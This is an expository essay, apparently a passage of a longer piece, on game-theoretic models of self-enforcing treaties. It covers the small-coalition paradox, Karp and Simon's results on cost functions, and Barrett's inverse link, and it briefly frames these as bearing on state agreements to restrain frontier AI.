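# Does the small-coalition paradox depend on its functional forms? Treaty theory and frontier AI restraint

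## How economists model a self-enforcing agreement

A self-enforcing agreement is one that every party keeps out of self-interest, without a court or police force to compel it. Economists have studied treaties between states in these terms since about 1990, mostly with environmental problems in mind. In their simplest models, only two or three states join, however many share the problem. Real agreements are larger. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts the average membership of an international environmental agreement at 25 countries, and cites Kolstad and Toman's name for the mismatch, the "Paradox of International Agreements". Karp and Simon (2013), in *Participation games and international environmental agreements*, showed that the prediction of small coalitions depends in part on the particular cost functions that earlier economists had used to keep the mathematics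 tractable.

An agreement to hold back frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, could face the same difficulty. Each state that gave up training or deploying such systems would bear the cost of its own restraint, while other states would share in any resulting safety, and no outside body could compel a state to join. The number of states the agreement could keep as members depends on the cost and benefit of restraint to each state, which are the two central functions in the models.

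### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

States cannot rely on a court to enforce a treaty the way firms can rely on one to enforce a contract. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains that a state injured by a broken treaty may go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or bear a penalty if it loses. States are also free never to sign a treaty. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) calls this freedom the essence of sovereignty, since international law has a norm that states comply with the treaties they have joined but none that they join.

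The freedom to stay out matters most when the treaty provides a public good, a benefit that nobody can be prevented from enjoying. A thicker ozone layer, for example, protects every country, including those that did nothing to restore it. A state that stays out can therefore free-ride, enjoying almost the same benefit as the members while bearing none of their costs.

In a simple example, two states can each contribute one or two units to a common good, and every unit is worth 1 to each state. The first unit costs its contributor 0.5 and the second costs another 1.5. A state that considers only its own payoff contributes one unit, because the second costs 1.5 and returns only 1 to it. If both states do this, each ends with 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If both contributed two units, each would have 4 − 2 = 2. But if one state contributes one unit while the other contributes two, the first gets 3 − 0.5 =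 2.5 and the second gets 3 − 2 = 1. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, because both states are better off if both contribute two units than if both contribute one, but each gains by contributing only one, whatever the other does.

A treaty can change the calculation if the other members react when one leaves. Suppose the two states have formed a coalition and one leaves. The other no longer has a partner whose benefit it takes into account, so it drops back to one unit. The state that left might have hoped for 2.5, but it gets 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would have got by staying. Barrett stresses in the FAO report that this punishment is credible, because the remaining members are only doing what is best for them in the new situation. But the punishment can be weak, and it usually is when many states share the problem.

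A state can leave a treaty or break it while still a member. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, therefore divides the literature into membership models, which assume compliance, and compliance models, which assume membership. Barrett argues that assuming compliance usually makes little difference to the analysis, because the worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as it would outside the treaty, so a threat that deters a state from leaving also deters it from cheating. This argument needs a slight correction where contributions become cheaper as more states make them.

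### From cartels to treaties

The model came from the study of price-fixing. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) considered an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and restrict output to raise the price. The rest, the competitive fringe, take that price as given and sell whatever quantity earns them the most. The high price corresponds to the public good, and the cartel's forgone sales are the contribution. Fringe firms always earn more than cartel members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the consequence for mergers in 1950, writing that their promoter can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

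Stigler concluded that such arrangements would tend to fall apart. d'Aspremont and colleagues replied that a firm thinking of leaving should compare its profit with what it would earn outside a cartel with one fewer member, not with what fringe firms earn today, because its departure would lower the price. They therefore defined a cartel as internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no fringe firm gains by joining. With a finite number of firms, a cartel that meets both conditions always exists. One can find it by starting with a single member and adding firms until the next one would not gain by joining.

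Knowing that a stable cartel exists gives little information about its size. In their worked example, with a linear demand curve and a cost of q²/2 for an output of q, the only stable cartel has three firms whenever the industry has at least four. Its share of the industry therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows. They left open whether the same would hold for more general demand and cost curves.

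Environmental economists began to study participation a few years later. In *International Environment Conventions* (1992), Hoel studied treaties that require the same percentage cut in emissions from every member, when pollution harms some countries more than others. He found that participation depends heavily on what a country compares joining with. If a country joins whenever it prefers the treaty to no treaty, half the countries in his numerical example accept a 50 per cent cut. Following a 1989 manuscript by Barrett, Hoel then applied a stricter test, under which a country joins only if it prefers joining to staying out while the others go ahead. Only two countries then cooperate, and the result hardly differs from having no agreement.

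Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, required a coalition to pass both tests, which they called profitability and stability. They also found that only a small number of countries cooperate. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar conclusion with two models. In one, states choose whether to sign; in the other, they play the same game repeatedly and may renegotiate after a breach. Both models imply that treaties can do little to improve on uncoordinated behaviour when many countries share the resource.

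### The participation game

The common core of these papers is a game in two stages. The notation below follows the 2012 working paper by Karp and Simon. There are N identical states. Each chooses a contribution q, which is whatever it does for the common good at its own expense, and Q is the sum of all contributions. A state's payoff is

B(Q) − C(q),

the benefit it draws from the total minus the cost of its own part.

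In the first stage, each state decides whether to join the agreement. In the second, the n members choose their contributions to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Because each unit benefits all n members, a member contributes until the cost of one more unit equals n times the benefit a single state gets from it. Each outsider maximises its own payoff, so it contributes until the cost of one more unit equals the benefit to itself alone. States foresee these contributions when they decide whether to join.

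That decision turns on the joiner's gain, written g(n). It is the change in a state's payoff when it becomes the n-th member instead of staying out:

g(n) = (payoff of a member when there are n members) − (payoff of an outsider when there are n − 1 members).

Both terms describe the same state, once as a member and once as an outsider, with everyone's contributions adjusted to its choice. A coalition of n states is stable if it is both internally stable, meaning g(n) ≥ 0, and externally stable, meaning g(n + 1) < 0. Only the first condition allows zero because, by convention, an indifferent state joins. If all N states are members, the external condition holds automatically because no state is left to join. Karp and Simon split g(n) into two parts, which lets them find its sign without first choosing a cost function.

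Economists model the second stage in two ways. In the simultaneous (Cournot) version, members and outsiders choose their contributions at the same time. In the leader (Stackelberg) version, members choose first and outsiders respond, much as the fringe firms respond to the cartel's price. The order does not matter when benefits are linear, meaning that each further unit contributed is worth the same however many there are already. An outsider's best contribution then does not depend on what anybody else does, so members gain nothing by moving first.

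### The standard case worked through

In the simplest complete example, B(Q) = Q and C(q) = q²/2. Each unit a state contributes is worth 1 to every state, and one more unit costs q when a state already contributes q.

An outsider weighs a benefit of 1 against a marginal cost of q and contributes 1. A member of an n-state coalition weighs a benefit of n against the same marginal cost and contributes n. The members together supply n × n = n² and the outsiders N − n, so that

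Q = n² + N − n.

A member's contribution costs it n²/2, leaving a net payoff of N − n + n²/2. An outsider's contribution costs only 1/2, leaving a net payoff of n² + N − n − 1/2. The table applies these formulas to an illustrative case of ten states.

| Members n | Total Q | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Joiner's gain g(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
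| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | −4 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | −31.5 |

Outside a coalition of two, a third state benefits from total contributions of 12 and bears a cost of 0.5. If it joins, it raises its own contribution from 1 to 3, and each existing member raises its contribution from 2 to 3. The total rises by 4, to 16, and the new member's cost also rises by 4, to 4.5. It breaks even, so by the convention it joins. If a fourth state joined, the total would rise by 6 but its own cost would rise by 7.5, so it stays out.

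The same comparison works for any n. Joining raises the total by 2(n − 1) and the joiner's cost by (n² − 1)/2. The difference is

g(n) = 2(n − 1) − (n² − 1)/2 = (n − 1)(3 − n)/2.

This is positive at two members, zero at three and negative at every larger number. The stable size is exactly three for any N of three or more, because the formula no longer contains N. The coalition stays small because the extra action a newcomer brings about grows in proportion to the coalition's size, while the newcomer's cost grows with the square of that size.

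Changing the units does not enlarge the stable coalition. The FAO report uses benefits of wQ and costs of cq²/2, with w = 10 and c = 0.25, which makes every payoff in the table 400 times as large. A third member earns 4,600 whether it joins or stays out, while a fourth would earn 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside. A lower c leads every state to contribute more but does not change the sign of g(n).

A coalition of three secures about 12 per cent of the gains from full cooperation. Total welfare among the ten states is 95 when each acts alone, 143 with a coalition of three and 500 when all act jointly, so the coalition gains 48 of a possible 405. Karp and Simon derive a general formula for this share, 12(N − 2) divided by N(N − 1)², where N is the number of states. With a hundred states, the share falls to roughly 0.1 per cent.

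The stable size of three depends on the tie-breaking convention that indifferent states join. If they stayed out, the stable size would be two. The model also cannot identify which three states join. An outsider earns 15.5 and a member 11.5, so each state would rather leave membership to others, and Barrett concedes in the FAO report that it is not obvious how states would reach the equilibrium in practice.

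### What the standard case assumes

Finus lists the rules that most membership models share. Together with the two payoff functions they make up the assumptions behind the number three:

1. **Identical states.** All N states have the same benefits and the same costs. Each acts as a single decision-maker and knows every payoff with certainty.
2. **One agreement.** States either join the one coalition on offer or act alone. They cannot form a rival or a regional one.
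3. **Open membership.** Members cannot turn an applicant away.
4. **One-shot play.** States decide on membership once, all at the same time, and then contribute once.
5. **Full joint effort.** Members choose the contributions that maximise their joint payoff, carry them out, and make no side payments to one another.
6. **Linear benefits.** B(Q) = Q, so the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first.
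7. **Quadratic costs.** C(q) = q²/2, so the cost of one more unit rises in a straight line.

The first five describe the states and the treaty's rules. The last two describe the problem the treaty is meant to solve, and a different problem may have different functions. In the FAO report, Barrett compared four pairs of functions, two of them with benefits that level off, and found stable memberships anywhere from zero to all N.

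### Three properties of a cost function

Assumption 7 contains three claims about costs, which are easy to confuse because "rising" and "convex" can each refer to more than one quantity. The tables below use invented figures for illustration.

Rising cost means only that contributing more costs more in total. The cost of each further unit may fall, as it does here:

| Units | Total cost | Cost of this unit | Change from the unit before |
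|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | −1 |

Convex total cost means that no further unit is cheaper than the one before. This is what economists usually mean by "convex costs". The increases may themselves get smaller, so that the cost of a further unit climbs and then flattens out:

| Units | Total cost | Cost of this unit | Change from the unit before |
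|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | +3 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | +2 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | +1 |

Convex marginal cost is a condition on the last column. The cost of one more unit rises at an increasing rate:

| Units | Total cost | Cost of this unit | Change from the unit before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | +2 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | +3 |

In terms of derivatives, the three properties are C′ > 0, C″ ≥ 0 and C‴ ≥ 0. The quadratic function has all three. Its successive units cost 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, each 1 more than the last, so C‴ is zero. This puts it on the border between functions whose marginal cost curve gets steeper and those whose curve gets flatter.

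Standard microeconomic theory requires only that total cost be convex. The third property entered the treaty literature through the functions economists chose for their examples, and Karp and Simon knew of no earlier paper in that literature whose cost function lacked it.

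## Small coalitions and the inverse link: two different claims

Economists call the pessimistic result of these models the "paradox of cooperation", a phrase they credit to Barrett's 1994 paper. In *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024) write that when states could gain a lot from full cooperation, few join and the agreement achieves little, while many may join when the possible gains are small, but then the agreement is unimportant.

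The small-coalition result is that stable coalitions have only two or three members, however many states share the problem. The inverse link is that large coalitions are stable only when the gains from cooperation are small. A model can produce the first result without the second, because if no stable coalition has more than three members, there are no large coalitions to which the inverse link could apply. In the literature, the two claims come from different payoff functions.

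### Linear benefits and quadratic costs: three members whatever the gains

The standard case gives a stable coalition of three. The FAO report has a formula for what is at stake. With benefits of wQ and costs of cq²/2, the gains from cooperation are

w²N(N − 1)²/2c.

With ten states, w = 10 and c = 0.25, the gains are 162,000. If c fell to 0.025, the gains would rise to 1,620,000. The stable coalition would still have three members, so membership and gains are not linked for a given number of states.

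In a world of three states, all three join, so the agreement secures the entire possible gain of 6w²/c, which can be arbitrarily large.

Something like an inverse link does appear when one compares problems that involve different numbers of states. With more states, the gains are larger and a three-member coalition is a smaller fraction of the total, falling from 100 per cent of three states to 3 per cent of a hundred. This may be why people associate the inverse link with the standard case. But the coalition has three members in both cases, and only the number of outsiders has changed.

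### Constant marginal cost: large coalitions when little is at stake

Karp and Simon discuss an example, drawn from a 2003 book by Barrett, in which membership does fall as the gains from cooperation rise. Each state can contribute up to one unit. Every unit is worth 1 to every state and costs its contributor c, where c is more than 1 but less than the total number of states. A state acting alone never contributes, because the cost exceeds its own benefit. A coalition of n states values each unit at n, so its members contribute one unit each if n is at least c, and nothing otherwise.

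The stable coalition has c members, rounded up to a whole number. Suppose c = 4.5 and five states have joined. Each gets a benefit of 5 and gives up 4.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one leaves, the other four together value a unit at 4, less than the 4.5 each must give up to provide it, so they stop contributing and every state ends with nothing. The fifth member therefore stays. A sixth state would lose by joining, because it already gets the benefit of 5 without contributing and would give up 4.5 to add a unit worth 1 to itself.

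If c = 95.5, the same reasoning gives 96 members, since no smaller coalition would gain by contributing. But each unit is worth 100 to the world and costs 95.5 to supply, so even full cooperation gains little. The table applies Karp and Simon's formulas to an illustrative case of 100 states.

| Cost c | Stable members | Potential gain | Gain secured | Share secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5 | 9,550 | 477.5 | 5% |
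| 25.5 | 26 | 7,450 | 1,937 | 26% |
| 49.5 | 50 | 5,050 | 2,525 | 50% |
| 75.5 | 76 | 2,450 | 1,862 | 76% |
| 95.5 | 96 | 450 | 432 | 96% |

This is the inverse link in its purest form, with linear benefits throughout. A high cost causes both the large membership and the small gain, because it makes each member indispensable and leaves little surplus on each unit.

The usual summary of the paradox, "small or unimportant," describes the two ends of the table but not the middle rows. When c = 49.5, half the states join and secure half of a substantial gain, which is more than the coalition secures at either end.

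Karp and Simon point to another consequence, that lowering the cost of contributing can make the world worse off. If c fell from 49.5 to 4.5, the potential gain would nearly double, but the gain secured would drop by four-fifths. The decline comes in jumps. While c stays between 4 and 5, the coalition keeps its five members and a lower cost raises the gain secured. When c reaches 4, four members are enough, the fifth leaves, and the gain secured drops from almost 480 to 384.

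A coalition of 96 does not contradict Karp and Simon's general theorem that, with linear benefits, convex marginal costs keep coalitions at three or fewer. The theorem assumes that the first unit costs a state no more than the state itself gains from it, but here every unit costs a state more than the state gains from it.

### Quadratic benefits, with members moving first

Barrett's own version of the inverse link comes from a different payoff function. The FAO report gives it as

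b(aQ − Q²/2)/N − cq²/2.

Costs are quadratic, as in the standard case, but benefits level off. One more unit is worth b(a − Q)/N to each state, which falls as the total, Q, rises and reaches zero when Q = a. In Barrett's comparison, membership under this pair of functions ranges from none to all N states, depending on the parameters. Each of the other three pairs gives a fixed number of members: three (or two, if only two states exist), two, and none. Barrett adds that, with many states, a large coalition forms only when the gap between full cooperation and no cooperation is very small.

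The result comes from the leader version of the game. The table below gives illustrative solutions to both versions for ten states, with a = 100 and b = 1. Only the cost parameter c changes from row to row.

| c | Total if each acts alone | Total if all act jointly | Gains from cooperation | Members, leader version | Share of gains secured, leader version | Members, simultaneous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
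| 100 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 361 | 2 | 4% | 2 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 50.0 | 1,674 | 2 | 6% | 2 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 920 | 3 | 22% | none |
| 0.25 | 80.0 | 97.6 | 158 | 4 | 11% | none |
| 0.1 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 33 | 6 | 20% | none |
| 0.05 | 95.2 | 99.5 | 9 | 8 | 51% | none |
| 0.01 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 100% | none |

From c = 10 downwards, the leader version behaves as Barrett described, with membership rising from two to ten while the gains fall from 1,674 to 0.4. In the last row, all ten states join and the agreement secures all the available gains, but they would have supplied 99.0 of the 99.9 units without it.

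The row for c = 0.1 shows why six states stay together. Each member contributes 9.8 units and each outsider 8.2. If one member left, the remaining five would cut back to 8.2 units each, knowing that the outsiders would make up part of the difference. The state that left would then be an outsider, and its best response would be to contribute 9.8 units, as it did before. It would save nothing, and the total would fall from 91.8 to 90.2. If a seventh state joined, its benefit would rise by about 1.5 and its cost by about 2.4, so it stays out.

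So members stay because moving first lets them pass part of the burden to outsiders. This also explains why the total is only about 1 per cent higher than with no agreement, even though six of the ten states have joined.

In this model, a large coalition implies small gains, but the gains can also be small when the coalition is small. The first row of the table has smaller gains than the second, yet only two states join in both. When contributions are very expensive, even full cooperation would supply few units, so both the gains and the coalition are small.

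The other qualification is that the gains from a large coalition are small compared with what states achieve without an agreement, but need not be small in absolute terms. Membership in this model depends on N and on the ratio of c to b, but not on a. If a were 10,000 instead of 100, the gains would be 10,000 times as large and coalition sizes would not change. All ten states would still join when c = 0.01, for gains of about 4,000.

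### Barrett's simulations of the repeated game

Barrett found a similar pattern in his repeated game. One of his simulations in the FAO report concerns rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve biological diversity. The benefit of conservation levels off, with its slope set by b, and each further unit of conservation costs more, at a rate set by c. He calculated the largest number of paying countries that could sustain full cooperation, and separately the gains from cooperation if there were 20 of them. These are his figures for b = 100:

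| c | Largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation | Gains from cooperation with 20 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,823.2 |
| 1 | 7 | 124.1 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 71 | 0.02 |

Barrett concluded that countries may be unable to sustain cooperation when it could increase net benefits substantially. Both qualifications from the one-shot game apply here too. For b = 1, he found that no group could sustain full cooperation at c = 1 or c = 10, although the gains were 20.5 in one case and 4.1 in the other. Whenever c is a hundredth of b, the largest group that can sustain it has seven countries, while the gains are 1.2, 12.4 and 124.1 for b = 1, 10 and 100 respectively.

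He acknowledged that his conclusion "emerges from rather special models" and might not survive changes to them. He still thought it reflected something fundamental: when very many countries share a resource, the others lose little if one defects, so they have little reason to react. This argument explains why large numbers make cooperation difficult, but not why membership should fall as the gains rise when the number of states is fixed. The standard case is a counterexample to any such general rule.

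### What happens when nobody moves first

In the simultaneous version, the large coalitions disappear. The illustration for ten states has a coalition of two when c is 10 or 100 and no coalition in the other rows. Members contribute more than they would alone, outsiders see less need to contribute and so contribute less, and the members cannot exploit that reaction. The payoff function is the same one that gave Barrett the inverse link, but changing the order of moves removes that link and leaves only the small-coalition result.

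More general work supports the comparison. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021), in *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, show that stable coalitions are larger in the leader version whenever contributions are strategic substitutes, meaning that a state does less when others do more. The ranking reverses if they are strategic complements, meaning that a state does more in response. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, conclude that without leadership the only stable coalition produces an outcome close to that with no agreement.

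The inverse link in Barrett's model therefore depends on an assumption about diplomacy as well as on a payoff function. A coalition must be able to commit to a contribution before outsiders choose theirs, and outsiders must believe that it will not revise its choice afterwards. A treaty with fixed targets might meet these conditions, but a group of states that adjusts its policy every year in response to everyone else probably would not.

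### The dispute over negative emissions

Barrett's states choose how much pollution to abate, and his payoff function allows them to abate more than they emit. If each of the ten states in the illustration initially emits 10 units, a total abatement of 100 would end all emissions. But when c = 0.05, each of the eight members abates about 10.5 units, so its emissions would have to be negative.

Two 2006 papers handled this problem differently. In *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis let countries choose their emissions but considered only cases in which emissions stay above zero. With quadratic functions and members moving first, they found that a stable coalition has at most four members. In *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, Rubio and Ulph also examined cases in which countries' emissions reach the lower limit of zero.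 Diamantoudi and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that larger coalitions can be stable at that limit.

The two findings are compatible because they cover different ranges of parameters. The requirement that emissions stay positive also applies to coalition sizes that states consider and reject, which excludes further cases. When c = 0.1, for instance, the six members of the stable coalition abate 9.8 units each, which leaves their emissions slightly positive. But members of a coalition of seven would abate 10.8 each, so the comparison that keeps the seventh state out involves negative emissions.

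Later papers sometimes drop the condition. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports that the limit of four holds for any number of countries when benefits and costs are quadratic. That claim is too broad. The limit holds for quadratic functions in the leader version as long as no country reaches zero emissions.

The dispute matters for the inverse link because it concerns the same large coalitions. If only cases with positive emissions count, stable coalitions have two to four members, and the small-coalition result more or less holds again. If countries can stop at zero emissions, large coalitions return. For other kinds of contribution, the question is whether a similar ceiling exists, such as stopping an activity entirely, and whether states would reach it.

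### From simulations to a proof

For a long time, the evidence for the paradox came largely from simulations like the ones above. In the working paper *International Environmental Agreements and the Paradox of Cooperation*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021) observe that economists had mostly worked out stable agreements for specific payoff functions and had based many of their conclusions on numerical examples. They instead solve analytically for the size of stable agreements, and many of their solutions generalise the results of Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, Rubio and Ulph, and McGinty (2020). The 2024 article by Finus and colleagues fully characterises membership and the actual and potential gains analytically.

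The proof removes one reason for doubt, that Barrett might have happened to choose parameter values that favoured his conclusion. But it holds only for the payoff functions it assumes, and it belongs to the family of models descended from Barrett's, where quadratic functions are usual. No proof could extend the paradox to every function that standard economic theory permits, because Karp and Simon had already found cost functions with which large coalitions are stable and secure large gains, both when benefits are linear and when they level off. It remains open whether the problem that a particular treaty addresses has payoffs of the kind the proof covers.

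Finus and colleagues also tested the paradox in their article on adaptation, which is spending that protects only the country that pays for it, such as on a sea wall. They found that the paradox holds under every combination of assumptions they considered except one, in which adaptation and emission cuts are strategic complements. They argue that the empirical evidence does not support that exception.

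### Why the paradox may not be paradoxical

Diamantoudi and colleagues offer an explanation for the inverse link. Most models give a country one decision, either how much to emit or how much to abate. They give it two. A country earns B(e) from the production that causes emissions e, pays C(x) to clean up an amount x, and suffers damage D from the world's net emissions, so that its welfare is

B(e) − D(net emissions) − C(x).

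This separates two effects that a single benefit function combines. In a model where countries choose only abatement, the benefit of abating includes both the damage avoided and the extra production that abatement makes possible, so a change in "benefits" could reflect either a more harmful pollutant or a more profitable industry.

In the leader version, a coalition's size determines the balance between two forces. Members take account of the harm they do to one another, which leads them to pollute less. They are also tempted to pollute more, because they know outsiders will respond by polluting less. A small coalition has few members to protect and many outsiders to exploit, so it pollutes more than the outsiders do, while a large one pollutes less. At a critical size between the two, the forces cancel and members behave exactly as they would with no agreement. The smallest stable coalition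 lies at or above that size.

As clean-up becomes cheaper, outsiders respond more strongly to what members do, the members' advantage from moving first grows, and the critical size rises towards the full number of countries. But when clean-up is cheap, countries also do most of it on their own, so the large coalition that forms changes very little. Diamantoudi and colleagues do not consider this paradoxical. Severe damage can also raise the critical size when clean-up is expensive, but a coalition of that size would need negative net emissions, which they regard as impossible.

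The ten-state illustration fits this account. At c = 0.1, the forces cancel at a coalition size of 5.5, and the stable coalition has six members. The account is less complete for general functions, because the critical size is only a lower bound on the stable size. Diamantoudi and colleagues say that the stable size may be close to this bound or far above it, and that there may be more than one stable size. They need quadratic functions to calculate the size exactly.

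The explanation also covers only one source of the inverse link. In the example with constant marginal cost, outsiders contribute nothing regardless of what members do, so moving first gives no advantage. Large coalitions hold together in that example because all contributions would end if a single member left.

### The corrected statement

The inverse link therefore does not depend on linear benefits and quadratic costs. Those two functions produce the small-coalition result, in which a coalition has three members whatever the size of the gains. The inverse link appears when each unit contributed, up to a capacity limit, has a constant cost that exceeds its benefit to the contributor. It also appears when benefits and costs are both quadratic and members can commit before outsiders respond. With quadratic functions, a large coalition implies gains that are small compared with what states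 would achieve on their own, but the reverse does not hold.

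## Why convex marginal costs keep coalitions at three or fewer

With linear benefits and quadratic costs, three states join an agreement regardless of how much it could achieve. Karp and Simon proved that, with linear benefits, no stable coalition has more than three members as long as marginal cost is convex. This half of their paper supports the pessimists because it extends the limit of three from one cost function to a large class of them.

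### Two steps to joining

Suppose n − 1 states have formed a coalition and another state is thinking of joining. If it joins, both it and the existing members contribute more. Karp and Simon analyse these changes as if they happened one after the other.

The newcomer first raises its contribution to the existing members' level while everybody else's stays the same. Karp and Simon call this unilateral action. The newcomer loses UA(n) from this step, because its old contribution was the best one for itself.

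Then all n members, including the newcomer, move up to the level that is best for a coalition of n. Karp and Simon call this the collective response. It leaves the newcomer better off, because the members are identical and what is best for the group is best for each of them. The gain is CR(n), and the joiner's gain is the difference between the two:

g(n) = CR(n) − UA(n).

In the standard case, a fourth state that joins a coalition of three first goes from 1 unit to 3. This adds 2 to its benefit and 4 to its cost, a loss of 2. All four members then go from 3 units to 4, which adds 4 to the newcomer's benefit and 3.5 to its cost, a gain of 0.5. Overall, the newcomer loses 1.5. The table shows the same calculation for other coalition sizes.

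| Members n | Loss from unilateral action, UA(n) | Gain from collective response, CR(n) | Joiner's gain g(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.5 | −31.5 |

The collective response is worth 0.5 at every coalition size, because each member always adds one unit. The loss grows with size, because members of a larger coalition contribute more and the newcomer has to raise its contribution further to match theirs.

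### A formula for any cost function

To go beyond quadratic costs, Karp and Simon describe each state by a function S(p), the contribution at which its marginal cost equals p. An outsider gets a benefit of 1 from each unit, so it contributes S(1), while a member of a coalition of n contributes S(n). For quadratic costs, S(p) = p.

They derive their formula by adding areas on a graph, but one can also reach it by comparing a member with a firm. Whenever a member contributes a unit, so do the other n − 1 members, so every unit it pays for brings it n units of benefit. It is in the position of a firm that sells its output at a price of n. Write π(p) for the profit of such a firm at price p, which is pS(p) − C(S(p)). The state's payoffs are then:

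- as the n-th member: π(n) + (N − n)S(1)
- as an outsider: π(1) + (n − 1)S(n − 1) + (N − n)S(1)

The term (N − n)S(1) is what the remaining outsiders contribute. It appears in both lines and cancels. When the price rises slightly, a firm's profit rises by the amount it sells times the increase in price, so the difference between π(n) and π(1) is the sum of S(p) over all prices from 1 to n. Hence

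g(n) = ∫₁ⁿ S(p)dp − (n − 1)S(n − 1).

The integral is what the state gains by having the others match its contributions. The term (n − 1)S(n − 1) is what it gives up, the existing members' contributions that it could have enjoyed without joining.

The formula does not contain N, so with linear benefits the total number of states does not affect the size of a stable coalition, whatever the cost function, except that a coalition cannot have more members than there are states. The only part of the cost curve that matters is the part between an outsider's contribution, S(1), and a member's contribution, S(n).

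Dividing the formula by n − 1 shows that the n-th state joins if the average of S(p) over prices from 1 to n is at least S(n − 1). When S is a straight line, its average equals its value at the midpoint, (n + 1)/2. The midpoint is above n − 1 when n is 2, equal to it when n is 3, and below it when n is larger, so three states join whatever the slope of the line.

### Proposition 1 and its premises

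Karp and Simon's Proposition 1 is that a stable coalition has at most two members if marginal cost is strictly convex, so that the cost of one more unit rises at an increasing rate. It needs these premises:

- Benefits are linear. Each state's best contribution then depends only on whether it is a member and on how many members there are.
- Members and outsiders choose their contributions simultaneously, although with linear benefits the order makes no difference.
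- States are identical, so a single function S describes them all.
- The first unit costs a state no more than the unit is worth to that state, or C′(0) ≤ 1. Outsiders then contribute up to the point where marginal cost equals 1.
- Marginal cost is strictly convex, which makes S strictly concave: each further increase in p draws out a smaller increase in contributions.

The coalition does reach the limit of two members. A second state gains by joining whenever a higher p leads to a higher contribution, because S(p) at prices between 1 and 2 then exceeds S(1). If marginal cost is linear, a third state breaks even and joins by the tie-breaking convention. Barrett had already found an instance of the proposition in 1994. According to Karp and Simon, he took a convex marginal cost function that others had used to estimate the cost of cutting greenhouse gases, and obtained a coalition of two.

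### The proof with similar triangles

Karp and Simon begin with linear marginal cost. Their graph plots the cost of one more unit against a state's contribution, so marginal cost is a rising straight line. Its height is 1 at the outsider's contribution, n − 1 at each existing member's contribution, and n at each member's contribution once the outsider joins.

In its unilateral step, the newcomer gets a benefit of 1 from each extra unit and bears the cost given by the line, so its loss is a triangle n − 2 high between the line and a horizontal at height 1. In the collective response, each extra unit brings the newcomer a benefit of n, so its gain is the triangle between the line and a horizontal at height n, which is 1 high whatever the value of n.

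The two triangles have the same shape because the same straight line forms the sloping side of both. The area of a triangle of fixed shape grows with the square of its height, so the loss is (n − 2)² times the gain. The loss equals the gain when n is 3, is four times the gain when n is 4, and is 64 times the gain when n is 10.

Now suppose that marginal cost is strictly convex. Draw the tangent to the curve at the existing members' contribution. The tangent forms two triangles like those above, and for any n of three or more the loss triangle is at least as large as the gain triangle. The curve lies above its tangent on both sides, which makes matters worse for the newcomer in two ways:

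- To the right, the curve reaches a height of n sooner than the tangent does. Members therefore raise their contributions by less, and the newcomer gains less than the triangle.
- To the left, the curve comes down to a height of 1 later than the tangent does. An outsider therefore starts from a lower contribution, pays more for the units along the way, and loses more than the triangle.

So the loss is strictly larger than the gain for every coalition of three or more. The test with averages gives the same result without a graph. When S is strictly concave, its average over an interval is below its value at the midpoint, and for three or more members, the midpoint is at most n − 1. This argument uses only Karp and Simon's formula, though they prove the proposition differently.

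They also show that the joiner's gain keeps falling as the coalition grows, so a large coalition would not hold together even if somebody could assemble it. With quadratic costs, for example, each member of a coalition of 50 would gain 1,151.5 by leaving.

### Other cost functions in the class

The following illustration applies the formula to four cost functions that have convex marginal costs.

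| Cost function | g(2) | g(3) | g(4) | g(5) | Stable members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q²/2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −4 | 3 |
| q³/3 | 0.22 | −0.03 | −0.53 | −1.21 | 2 |
| e^q − 1 | 0.39 | −0.09 | −0.75 | −1.50 | 2 |
| q²/2, with no contribution above 2 possible | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The third state comes close to joining in the second and third rows. With a cost of q³/3, it would lose only 0.03 by joining, so a small inducement would bring it in. The fourth state has a clear reason to stay out in every row.

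The last row has a ceiling on contributions, which a state reaches when it has stopped an activity entirely. A ceiling is an extreme form of convex marginal cost, since the marginal cost curve turns vertical there. It can make large coalitions stable when benefits level off and members move first. Here it shrinks the coalition from three to two, because the two members already contribute all they can and would not change their contributions if a third state joined.

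### When no state would contribute alone

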